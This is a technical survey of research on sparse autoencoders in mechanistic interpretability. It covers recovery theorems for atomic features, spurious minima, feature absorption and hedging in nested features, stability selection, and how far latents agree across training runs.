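*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes how training can get stuck before it finds the true directions, using an example with two features, two latents and an encoder that keeps only the latent with the larger activation on each token. Suppose the features are equally common, never occur together, and have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the encoder keeps the first latent for both features, that latent's direction settles halfway between them and captures 80% of each one's squared length. The second latent never activates, so it receives no gradient. Small changes to the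 encoder don't change which latent it keeps, so no small step lowers the error, even though the true directions would reduce it to zero.

Tang and colleagues state a general theorem that such spurious minima exist for every grouping of features that an encoder can produce. Their two-feature argument optimises the decoder but holds the encoder fixed, which does not always suffice to show a minimum. If the features were perpendicular and one were more common, the shared latent would turn towards the common feature and respond less and less to the other, until the idle latent could represent the other feature instead.

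The existence of bad minima also doesn't show how often training ends in one. Many SAE designs directly address this problem by reviving latents that have stopped activating. The TopK SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency test evidently avoided such a minimum, since it recovered nearly every feature.

### Atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best argument that SAEs find something real. They postulate that the model has a fixed dictionary D of M directions, and that every representation is an exact sum of at most K of them, with nonnegative strengths. The dictionary must also satisfy the lower half of restricted isometry at order 2K, which means that for some constant γ > 0, ‖Dz‖ ≥ γ‖z‖ for every z with at most 2K nonzero entries. They call the features of this dictionary atomic, and call K its description length.

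Earlier uniqueness theorems compared dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. A researcher training an SAE doesn't know the true dictionary's size M or sparsity K, so Theorem 1 allows a competing dictionary to differ in both. The theorem assumes that every combination of K features occurs on some possible input, with strengths that vary freely. The competing dictionary must also reproduce every representation exactly and satisfy the same lower bound as the true one.

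- It can't have a description length below K.
- If it has fewer than M directions, its description length is at least 2K.
- If it has exactly M directions and description length K, it is the atomic dictionary, up to order.

The paper gives the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and might replace the words "tree" and "sidewalk" with a single word for both. To describe a tree alone, they would then need another word that cancels the sidewalk. The vocabulary is no smaller, and a simple description has become longer. The proof links each atomic direction to the competing directions needed to reproduce it. Below a description length of 2K, every group of atomic directions needs at least as many competing ones. Hall's marriage theorem then pairs each atomic direction with a different competing one, so a competing dictionary needs at least M directions.

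The lower bound on the competitor excludes, for example, a dictionary with separate latents for French, legal language and their normalised sum, because the three directions are linearly dependent. It allows near-duplicates like those that Chaudhry and colleagues found, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, only if γ is 0.1 or less.

Theorem 2 is closer to practice, since it covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. The tail mass T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atoms after the m-th. A dictionary of m directions recovers atom i if

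pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the atom, and that some latent is active on nearly the same inputs.

The condition makes sense because the theorem considers only dictionaries whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible for their size. A dictionary made of the m most common atoms makes errors only on inputs that contain a rarer atom, which are at most a share T(m) of all inputs, and the best dictionary of that size does at least as well. If a dictionary represented a common atom i badly, it would lose accuracy on a share pᵢ of inputs, and for a large enough pᵢ its error would exceed the theorem's limit.

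For example, suppose the 32 most common atoms are each active on half of all inputs, and each later atom i is active on a fraction 512/i² of inputs. Then about 32 atoms are active at a time, and T(m) is about 512/m. The number of atoms the theorem guarantees depends on C, but the theorem doesn't give a numerical value for C.

| Directions, m | Tail mass T(m) | Atoms guaranteed if C = 1 | If C = 10 |
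|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.125 | 64 | 0 |
| 131,072 | 0.004 | 362 | 114 |

With C = 10 and 4,096 directions, an atom would have to be active on 125% of inputs for its recovery to be guaranteed, which is impossible. The number of guaranteed atoms grows more slowly than the dictionary, so their share shrinks. If frequencies fall as i^(−α), with α above 1, the number grows like m^(1−1/α). Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover a much larger proportion in simulations, and they regard the bound as loose.

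Theorem 2 also requires that exactly K atoms are active on each input, and that no atom is always present when another is. Its most important assumption may be that the error is near-optimal. Most of the SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency test were far from the optimum, so the theorem does not apply to them.

(Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final ones, with verification in the proof language Lean.)

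### Agreement across sizes and training data

If the postulate holds, features in small SAEs should reappear in larger ones, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of 90 million texts, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

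In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching by correlated activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as Theorem 2 predicts.

To compare directions across data, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. When they applied principal component analysis to the same collections, at most 15% of directions matched, and usually almost none did.

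These results count against the view that SAE directions are arbitrary, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would never reach a similarity of 0.7. But an equal blend of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each of them, so a mixed direction in a small SAE could count as persistent if a larger SAE contained either of its parts. SAEs trained with the same method on similar data might also have the same errors.

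The comparison with principal components is weaker than it looks, because many components explain nearly equal amounts of variance and a slight change in the data can rotate those among themselves. There are also fewer principal components than learned directions, so each has fewer chances of a match. Some of the five collections were also similar to each other, since one contained the other four and two of those four were random portions of the same material. The split between datasets built from Wikipedia and the rest is a more demanding test.

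Whether the findings also carry over to the activations inside a language model is still an open question, and Peng and colleagues name testing this as a natural next step. A single token's activation has to carry information for predicting the next token, some of it dense or circular, and the postulate doesn't allow for noise.

### Recovery only under extreme sparsity

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a much less favourable verdict in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They conclude that an SAE with no bias and the same weights for its encoder and decoder fully recovers the features only when the features are extremely sparse.

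One of the paper's examples uses the planar dictionary of three directions 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE has exactly the right directions, but its code is (0.3, 0, 0). In another example, features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, and the code contains only their difference, 0.2.

In both examples the directions are correct, and only the codes are wrong. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because the first activation is identical to one with strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A solver would return those values, so the encoder causes only the difference between (0.4, 0.2, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0).

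When almost every input with any active feature has only one, the features don't interfere and the codes are exact. Features must be very rare to meet this condition. If 4,096 independent features are each absent 99% of the time, an average of about 41 are active on each token. For only 1% of the tokens with any active feature to have more than one, each feature would have to be active on fewer than one token in 200,000.

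The recovery theorems of Cui and colleagues also assume that no two directions have a positive overlap. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can satisfy this. The limit is 1,536 in 768 dimensions, so the theorems do not cover the running example. The paper's synthetic data also violates the assumption, because it has 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. In those experiments, each latent responded to fewer features as sparsity increased, which supports the general trend but does not locate a threshold.

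The favourable half of the result has a further gap, because the analysis omits the sparsity penalty. Suppose that four features point along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and only one is active at a time. With a plain ReLU encoder, four latents rotated by 45 degrees reconstruct every activation perfectly, using two latents where the true dictionary uses one. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the claim that the true one is the unique optimum is false in this case. A sparsity penalty, or a limit of one active latent, would favour the true directions.

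Cui and colleagues propose weighting the loss toward the dimensions that seem least mixed. On Pythia-160M, this raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The gain is useful, but a latent can be easy to describe without matching a true feature.

### Training latents to match feature frequencies

The results so far either assume a good optimum or show that training can miss it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, instead analyse the training process itself. In synthetic data, they found that a latent learns a feature reliably when it is active about as often as the feature is. If the feature has frequency f, the latent's frequency p should lie roughly between

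f and the smaller of √f and d·f

ignoring logarithmic factors. In the running example f is about 1%, so latents that are active on 1% to 10% of tokens should work. The range starts to narrow when there are more than about d² features, which for 768 dimensions means 590,000.

Nobody knows in advance how often a language model's features occur, so Group Bias Adaptation covers a wide range of frequencies. It divides the latents into groups with target frequencies such as 10%, 5% and 2.5%, down to 0.01%. Ordinary gradient steps train the weights, and the method adjusts the encoder's offsets separately. It periodically lowers the offset of any latent that is active more often than its target, and raises the offset of any that is hardly ever active.

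For a simplified version of the method with one group, Chen and colleagues prove that training finds every feature within a fixed number of steps. The proof assumes random Gaussian directions, no noise, and a small constant number s of active features (equally strong in the simplest version). It also requires an SAE with at least about m/pˢ latents. For 4,096 features with three active, the conditions on p imply at least 70 billion latents, and with 40 active they imply far too many to build. The method works with far fewer in practice, so the theorem is better evidence for why frequencies matter than for how wide an SAE should be.

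The frequency targets helped most when the number of active features varied. In one test with 128 features in 42 dimensions, half the activations contained three features and half contained 20. The table shows how many features each SAE recovered with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

| Training method | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| TopK, 20 active latents | 98.4% |
| TopK, 30 active latents | 24.2% |
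| TopK, 50 active latents | 23.4% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, wide range of targets | 100% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, badly chosen targets | 3.9% |

The last row shows that the method depends on covering the right frequencies, though a wide range is easier to choose than a single correct k. On Gemma 2 2B, the method scored best on four of nine benchmark measures, including explained variance and the share of latents in use, but was unexceptional on several others.

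### Where the verdicts come apart

| | Features active at once | Feature directions | Encoder and training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | K, in varied combinations | Lower half of RIP | Any encoder, error assumed near the best possible | Common features recovered |
| Cui and colleagues | Almost never more than one | No positive overlaps | One layer with shared weights, best error assumed | Full recovery only in this case |
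| Tang and colleagues | Almost never more than one | Small overlaps | One layer, local minima examined | Training can stop at mixed directions |
| Chen and colleagues | A small fixed number | Random | One layer, training itself analysed | All features, given enough latents |

Much of the apparent conflict between Peng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues comes from their different assumptions about the encoder. Theorem 2 allows the code to be any function of the activation, including the output of a slow solver, while Cui and colleagues allow only one pass with the decoder's own weights. An SAE could therefore learn the common directions, as Theorem 2 predicts, and still estimate their strengths incorrectly on tokens where many directions are active. The spurious minima that Tang and colleagues describe don't contradict Theorem 2 either, because it assumes that training has avoided them.

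The assumption that features occur in varied combinations also matters because the sparse reconstruction objective can itself favour merged or split directions. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that this can happen even with unlimited data and without the limits of a particular encoder. It also shows that recovering a feature's direction implies recovering when it is active, or the reverse, only under special conditions, such as when single features dominate the events that shape each latent.

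Text routinely violates the assumption. A mention of the Golden Gate Bridge is always a mention of a bridge, so no token can have the specific feature without the general one. Intersecting supports can still isolate the general direction, because other bridges share it. But the specific direction always appears together with the general one, so any other direction in the plane the two span could replace it without making the codes less sparse, as long as the strengths stay nonnegative. Peng and colleagues use a separate theorem for such nested features, which guarantees that we can recover when the latents are active, but not their exact directions.

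## Nested features and why dictionaries split or merge them

Two features are nested if one, the child, is present only when the other, the parent, is present. For example, any text that mentions a labrador also mentions a dog. Sparse dictionaries often represent nested features in unexpected ways, and much of this follows from the training objective.

### Why one latent costs less than two

Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions p and c, and each has strength 1 when present. The activation is p if only the parent is present, and p + c if both are. The true dictionary contains p and c. An alternative dictionary contains p and (p + c)/√2, the sum scaled to length one. Both reproduce every activation exactly, but their L1 penalties differ. In the bottom row, the parent is present on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%.

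| Token | L1 cost with p and c | L1 cost with p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The alternative also has fewer active latents, averaging 0.25 per token instead of 0.30. No dictionary can have a lower L1 penalty on these data. The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so the entries of an exact code must add up to at least the length of the activation, and the alternative reaches this minimum on every token. The penalty therefore favors creating a composite direction during training, whereas in the earlier example of French legal text, the lasso selected one that was already in the dictionary.

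In the alternative dictionary, the parent's latent has the correct direction but is off whenever the child is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, because the child's latent has absorbed the parent's direction. They trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of activations and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features appeared only together with the common one, the SAE learned the alternative dictionary for that pair and still recovered the other two.

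Feature splitting is a related change in which several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a smaller one. Dorrell cites an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into latents for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII text.

### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used a concept with known labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, then recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they compared a linear probe with the SAE latent that matched it best. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did. In the sparsest SAEs, the letter latents were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and in the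 least sparse SAEs the opposite happened.

One SAE had a latent that was active on most words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

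Chanin and colleagues then switched off latents one at a time to see which the model relied on to name the first letter. On "short", the latent for that word had by far the largest effect. After they removed the part of its direction along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The information that "short" begins with S was therefore still in the SAE's reconstruction, but a researcher who checked only the "starts with S" latent would have missed it.

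Splitting was easier to deal with. In another SAE, one latent responded to words with a lowercase l and another to words with a capital L. A classifier using both latents detected the letter much better than one using either alone, so the concept could be recovered from an identifiable pair of latents.

To measure absorption, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly while all the letter's own latents were off. They counted a case as absorption only if one other latent aligned slightly with the probe and had a much larger effect than any other. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including L1 SAEs on two other models and TopK SAEs on one of them.

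The measure probably understates the problem, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the letter's latent is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token. However, absorption may be especially likely with spelling, since a word's first letter never changes.

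### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different error. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one exactly. They then nested the features, with the parent present in 25% of activations and the child in 5%. The latent mixed the two, an error they call feature hedging. Its cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent.

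The cause is the same trade-off as in the earlier example, where the SAE could use only one latent at a time. If we ignore the decoder's offset, a 13-degree tilt towards the child lowers the average squared error from 0.2 to 0.153 on activations that contain the parent.

Hedging therefore comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent hedging when features are nested, because adding some of the child's direction to the parent's latent never activates that latent on additional tokens. A stronger penalty can help if the features are only positively correlated and the child sometimes occurs without the parent. If the features tend to exclude each other, the latent takes on a negative component of the feature that has no latent of its own, and a stronger penalty again makes no difference. When the SAE had two latents,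 it learned both correlated features correctly.

To measure hedging on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training, using an unextended copy as a control. If the old latents had contained parts of the new features, training should remove those parts once the new features have their own latents. They therefore measured how much the old latents' directions changed within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the change within the space spanned by 64 random directions. Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, but it was still present at 65,536. The random baseline may be too low, because any further training is likely to move latents within the directions where activations vary most, and the new latents probably lie in those directions too.

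Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but they show more hedging because each of their inner dictionaries is in effect a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting the weight of each level improved the balance between absorption and hedging but eliminated neither.

### A condition that every optimal dictionary satisfies

Dorrell shows that the L1 objective with nonnegative codes cannot leave strictly nested features as they are. Let z̄ⱼ be latent j's average activation over all tokens, and let dᵢ be latent i's direction. At any local optimum, the following must hold for every latent i:

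the vector with entries 1 − dᵢᵀdⱼ lies in the convex hull of the vectors with entries zⱼ/z̄ⱼ, taken over the tokens where zᵢ = 0

The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages. For a single pair of latents, the condition becomes

min(zⱼ/z̄ⱼ) ≤ 1 − dᵢᵀdⱼ ≤ max(zⱼ/z̄ⱼ), over the tokens where zᵢ = 0

Suppose latent i represents dogs and latent j represents labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the minimum and maximum are both zero. The latents' cosine similarity must then be 1, so they have the same direction. Strictly nested features with different directions therefore cannot both have their own latents at an optimum.

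Tilting the labrador direction slightly towards the dog direction lets the dog latent be less active on every labrador token, which lowers the L1 penalty. If the labrador feature sometimes appeared without the dog feature, the tilt would require the dog latent to go negative on those tokens. Keeping it nonnegative would require raising its activity everywhere else and adjusting the offset b, which usually raises the penalty by more than the tilt lowers it.

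Splitting and absorption both solve the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting gives each breed its own latent, while absorption also keeps a dog latent that activates only on dogs whose breed has no latent. Mutually exclusive latents with perpendicular directions satisfy the condition as long as some tokens activate none of them.

Hedging also occurs when a nested feature has no latent of its own. If labradors appear only with dogs and the dictionary contains only a dog latent, an optimal dictionary must mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

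Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass derived conditions of this kind in 2010 for dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, without assuming how the data arose. Dorrell calls his condition an exact analogue of theirs in a slightly different setting. In 2018, Siqi Wu and Bin Yu, who also helped to discover the irrepresentable condition, instead assumed a model of the data and gave a sufficient and almost necessary condition for its true dictionary to be a local optimum. Dorrell's approach can be applied to a language model whose true features are unknown, but it cannot show whether an optimal dictionary is the true one.

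### What the GPT-2 test shows

Dorrell tested the condition on an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 activations of GPT-2 small using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of 65,024 tokens from that collection. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, again with no violations. A partial search of larger sets, with up to 100 latents each, also found none.

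When Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers, there were 22 violating pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. Violations also appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. One latent that responds to foreign words within English text is active almost everywhere on French text, so latents for ordinary grammar become nested inside it. In OpenWebText, those grammar latents are almost always active without it.

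On the training data, this SAE's common latents are not strictly nested, as the theory predicts for an optimum. GPT-2 small could still have nested features, because a dictionary that had absorbed every parent feature would give the same result. Absorption removes the nesting between latents.

The pairwise test is also lenient. If a child's latent is active on 1% of tokens, always with equal strength, then one token where it is active without its parent gives a ratio of 100. Since 1 − dᵢᵀdⱼ is never more than 2, the pair passes even if the parent was active on the other 649 tokens where the child was. The frequency cut-offs exclude most of the dictionary, probably including most latents for single words, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

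A violation is evidence that an SAE no longer suits its data, but an SAE can also fit poorly without any violations. There were none at layers 7 and 9, although the SAE failed to explain 30% and 25% of the variance there, compared with 14% at layer 8.

### When latents are unlimited

With enough latents, the L1 objective favours splitting until every activation has its own latent. If two latents with different directions are active on a token, a single latent pointing along that token's activation would reconstruct it equally well with a smaller L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide SAE also had one latent per activation because only one latent could be active at a time, but the L1 penalty leads to the same result without that limit.

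Activations can share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the decoder's offset b, and activations within distance λ of b need no latent. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm. A local optimum is global if no activation has a residual longer than λ, because no additional latent could then lower the loss.

Real activations seldom lie on exactly the same ray, so the limit would require roughly one latent per token. SAEs have thousands of latents and billions of tokens, so they are far from this limit. Still, it implies that enlarging an L1 dictionary need not make it converge on a fixed set of features, even with perfect optimisation and unlimited data.

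### Parents that return in larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about large dictionaries. Their Theorem 3 extends the recovery result for common atoms to nested ones, for families of one parent and two children. Whenever a family is active, the parent and exactly one child are active, and each child's chance of being the active one is at least some fixed value. The active features' strengths vary freely between 0 and 1. As in Theorem 2, the dictionary must have the correct description length and an error within a constant factor of the best possible.

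If family i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs, a dictionary of m directions recovers when each of its three features is active, provided that

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m/3)

Here T(m/3) is the total frequency of all families except the m/3 most common, and C is an unspecified constant. We divide m by three because each family needs three latents.

A parent feature can lose its own latent at intermediate dictionary sizes and regain it at larger ones. Suppose the parent has two children. If the dictionary has one latent for the family, the best direction is mostly the parent's, and the latent is active for every member. With two latents, the best choice is one for each combination of parent and child, so no latent covers the whole family. With three, the parent and both children can each have their own.

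Peng and colleagues looked for this pattern in their SAEs on two text-embedding models. They used the first letters of 200,000 words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the classification of 123,495 species. For each category, they chose the best single latent and threshold on one part of the data and tested them on the rest. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest for SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

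For example, the parent feature for words beginning with "a" is lost and then returns. The table gives the share of words in each of three groups that activated the "a" latent in SAEs on the Gemini embedding model.

| Latents | Active per text, k | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for the three groups detected 78% to 89% of each group's words. The direction of each of these latents also contained part of the "a" direction, as absorption predicts. In the largest SAE, the parent and the children all had their own latents.

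However, the larger SAEs also had a larger k. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same k of 128, the loss at intermediate sizes disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a larger k preserves parents than that a larger dictionary restores them.

Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs from the largest Gemini SAE, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. This doesn't contradict Dorrell's finding of no nested pairs in GPT-2 small. Peng and colleagues required the parent to be active on roughly 70% or more of the child's inputs, whereas under Dorrell's pairwise test a single exception can be enough for a pair to count as not nested. The SAEs in Peng's study were also trained without an L1 penalty.

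### Where the two analyses part

One difference is how strong a child may be relative to its parent. If the parent has strength u and the child has strength v, then for any number t

up + vc = (u + tv)p + v(c − tp)

Complete absorption corresponds to t = −1, which gives the parent's latent the activation u − v. This is zero if the two strengths are always equal, as in the opening example. But it is negative whenever the child is stronger than the parent, and a nonnegative code does not allow negative activations. Peng and colleagues assume that the child can be stronger. In exact reconstructions of this form, t must then be zero or positive, and both latents are active on exactly the same inputs as the true features.

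The L1 penalty can still cause partial absorption under that assumption. Suppose that u and v vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1 when both features are present, and that the child's latent is tilted to point along c + 0.2p. The parent's latent now needs an activation of only u − 0.2v, so the average L1 cost falls from 1 to about 0.92. On about a tenth of these tokens, u is less than 0.2v and the parent's latent is off, which adds less than 0.001 to the average squared error. With λ = 0.01, the tilt lowers the total loss.

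As the tilt gets smaller, the reduction in the penalty shrinks in proportion to the tilt but the error shrinks with its cube, so some tilt is worthwhile however small λ is. This agrees with Dorrell's result that strictly nested features are never stable. With a weaker penalty, though, the best tilt is smaller and leaves fewer gaps in the parent's activity. An SAE with a fixed k that is large enough for both features gains nothing from the tilt, because it has no penalty to reduce. If k is too small, absorption is useful because it frees a latent for something else.

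The two analyses also define success differently. Dorrell's condition concerns both directions and codes, so a tilted child direction counts as a departure from the true features. Theorem 3 guarantees only that each latent is active on the right inputs. With a fixed k, every positive t in the equation above gives an equally accurate and sparse code, so the child's direction is undetermined. A dictionary could therefore detect labradors reliably but give a misleading direction for steering the model towards them.

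In SAEs trained on language model activations, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries, and they also found it in TopK SAEs. Peng and colleagues' account could still explain this if those dictionaries were of intermediate size or had too small a k, but nobody appears to have tested that by varying size and k separately on token activations. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* adds that absorption can depend on the order in which a dictionary acquires its latents, because each latent changes what remains for the next to explain. Two training runs on the same data could therefore absorb different features.

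## Repeated training runs and stability selection

Two training runs can learn different latents from the same data, so a natural precaution is to train repeatedly and trust only the latents that recur. Stability selection, a statistical procedure of this kind for regression, comes with a bound on the number of false selections.

### Selecting variables on random halves of the data

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) introduced a procedure that draws a random half of the observations, runs a selector such as the lasso on that half, and records the variables selected. After about 100 repetitions, the procedure keeps every variable that the selector chose on at least a fraction π of the halves, with π usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

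One test of stability selection used 115 samples of a bacterium, with the expression levels of 4,088 genes as the variables and vitamin B2 production as the response. The values of all but six genes were shuffled, which destroyed any real connection between the shuffled genes and the response. The lasso, with λ chosen by prediction error, still selected 14 shuffled genes. Under stability selection, at least four of the six intact genes stood out clearly from the rest.

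If p is the number of candidate variables and q is the average number selected on a half, the expected number of irrelevant variables that the procedure keeps is at most

q²/((2π − 1)p)

With p = 1,000, q = 50 and π = 0.9, this is 2,500/800, or about 3. The proof is easiest to follow with these numbers.

- If the selector does no worse than random guessing and has no favourites among the irrelevant variables, it picks any one of them on a given half with probability at most 50/1,000 = 0.05.
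- Two halves with no observations in common are independent, so the selector picks that variable on both with probability at most 0.05² = 0.0025.
- A variable chosen on 90% of halves is missing from 10% of them. When the data are split in two, both halves must therefore choose it in at least 80% of splits.
- A share that averages at most 0.0025 can reach 0.8 with probability at most 0.0025/0.8, or 0.0031 (Markov's inequality). There are at most 1,000 irrelevant variables, which gives 3.1.

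The bound limits the expected number of false selections, not their proportion, so if the procedure keeps only five variables, three of them could be false. Making the selector stricter lowers the bound considerably because q is squared. With q = 20, the bound falls to 0.5.

The "no favourites" assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability, fails when one irrelevant variable resembles the relevant ones more than the other irrelevant variables do. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than one would like, although the bound held up well in their tests on two real sets of variables. The independence of the two halves is just as important. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) notes that larger subsamples would need a different bound, and *2D Stability Selection* (2026) requires the selector to use only its own half of the data,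 even when setting tuning parameters such as λ.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the exchangeability and random-guessing assumptions. Their version draws the halves in complementary pairs, and its guarantee holds even with a single pair. However, the guarantee now limits how many variables the procedure keeps among those that the selector rarely chooses, whether or not they are relevant. It therefore doesn't cover irrelevant variables that the selector often chooses. In the example above, of the variables with at most a 5% chance of selection on a half, the procedure keeps, on average, at most a sixteenth as many as one run on a half would select.

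### A false variable that every half selects

Such variables are easy to construct. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated two relevant variables and an irrelevant third that was correlated with both. When each correlation exceeded 0.5, the irrepresentable condition failed and the lasso always included the irrelevant variable. The earlier example, in which an absent direction overlaps two active ones by 0.6, is the same case. Rerunning the lasso on other halves of the data repeats the error, so stability selection keeps the irrelevant variable with a selection rate near 100%.

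Their remedy, the randomised lasso, also varies the penalties at random. Suppose each variable's penalty is λ or 2λ with equal probability, and λ is small. With overlaps of 0.6, the lasso leaves out the third variable, which is the false one, when its penalty exceeds 0.6 times the sum of the other two. That happens in three of the eight combinations of penalties, so the false variable appears in about 63% of runs and the true ones in nearly all, and a cut-off of 0.9 now separates them.

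Randomisation does not solve the harder case, in which the false direction is the normalised sum of the two true ones. The lasso then selects the false direction in seven of the eight combinations and the true pair in one. The theorem for the randomised lasso excludes this case because it requires small sets of variables to be far from linearly dependent.

### How many latents two seeds share

SAE researchers usually repeat training on the same data with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same tokens in the same order. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents. Two with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Larger dictionaries and values of k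 reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent independently had a 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore be much more reproducible than others.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, yet its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

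Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much higher consistency is achievable. They report an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between paired decoder directions for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. This average cannot be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is a share of latents. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that three-quarters of pairs are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.2. The reported data fall between these extremes, with about 83% of pairs above 0.58. Song and colleagues also chose each design's settings to maximise consistency.

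Song and colleagues base their theoretical case on the uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries, which require the spark condition. They argue that training favours this condition by pushing the encoder to recover every k-sparse code from the activation that code produces. But O'Neill and colleagues use a rank argument to show that no one-layer encoder can do this exactly when latents outnumber dimensions, so trained SAEs can only approach the ideal that the theory describes.

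The two groups also disagree about whether L1 or TopK SAEs are more consistent across runs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between L1-trained SAEs than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. Many latents in Song and colleagues' standard L1 SAE were rarely active, and rare latents were the least consistent in every design. In their TopK SAE, latents active fewer than three times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 across runs, compared with 0.96 for the most active.

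### What counts as the same latent

Latents have no fixed order, so any count of the latents two runs share depends on the rule for pairing them. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They run it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and call a latent shared if both pairings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

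The cut-off can completely change the conclusion. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on little data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the share of latents that meet each part of the rule on Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings | Same partner, both similarities at least 0.7 |
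|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU with L1 | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU with L1 | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

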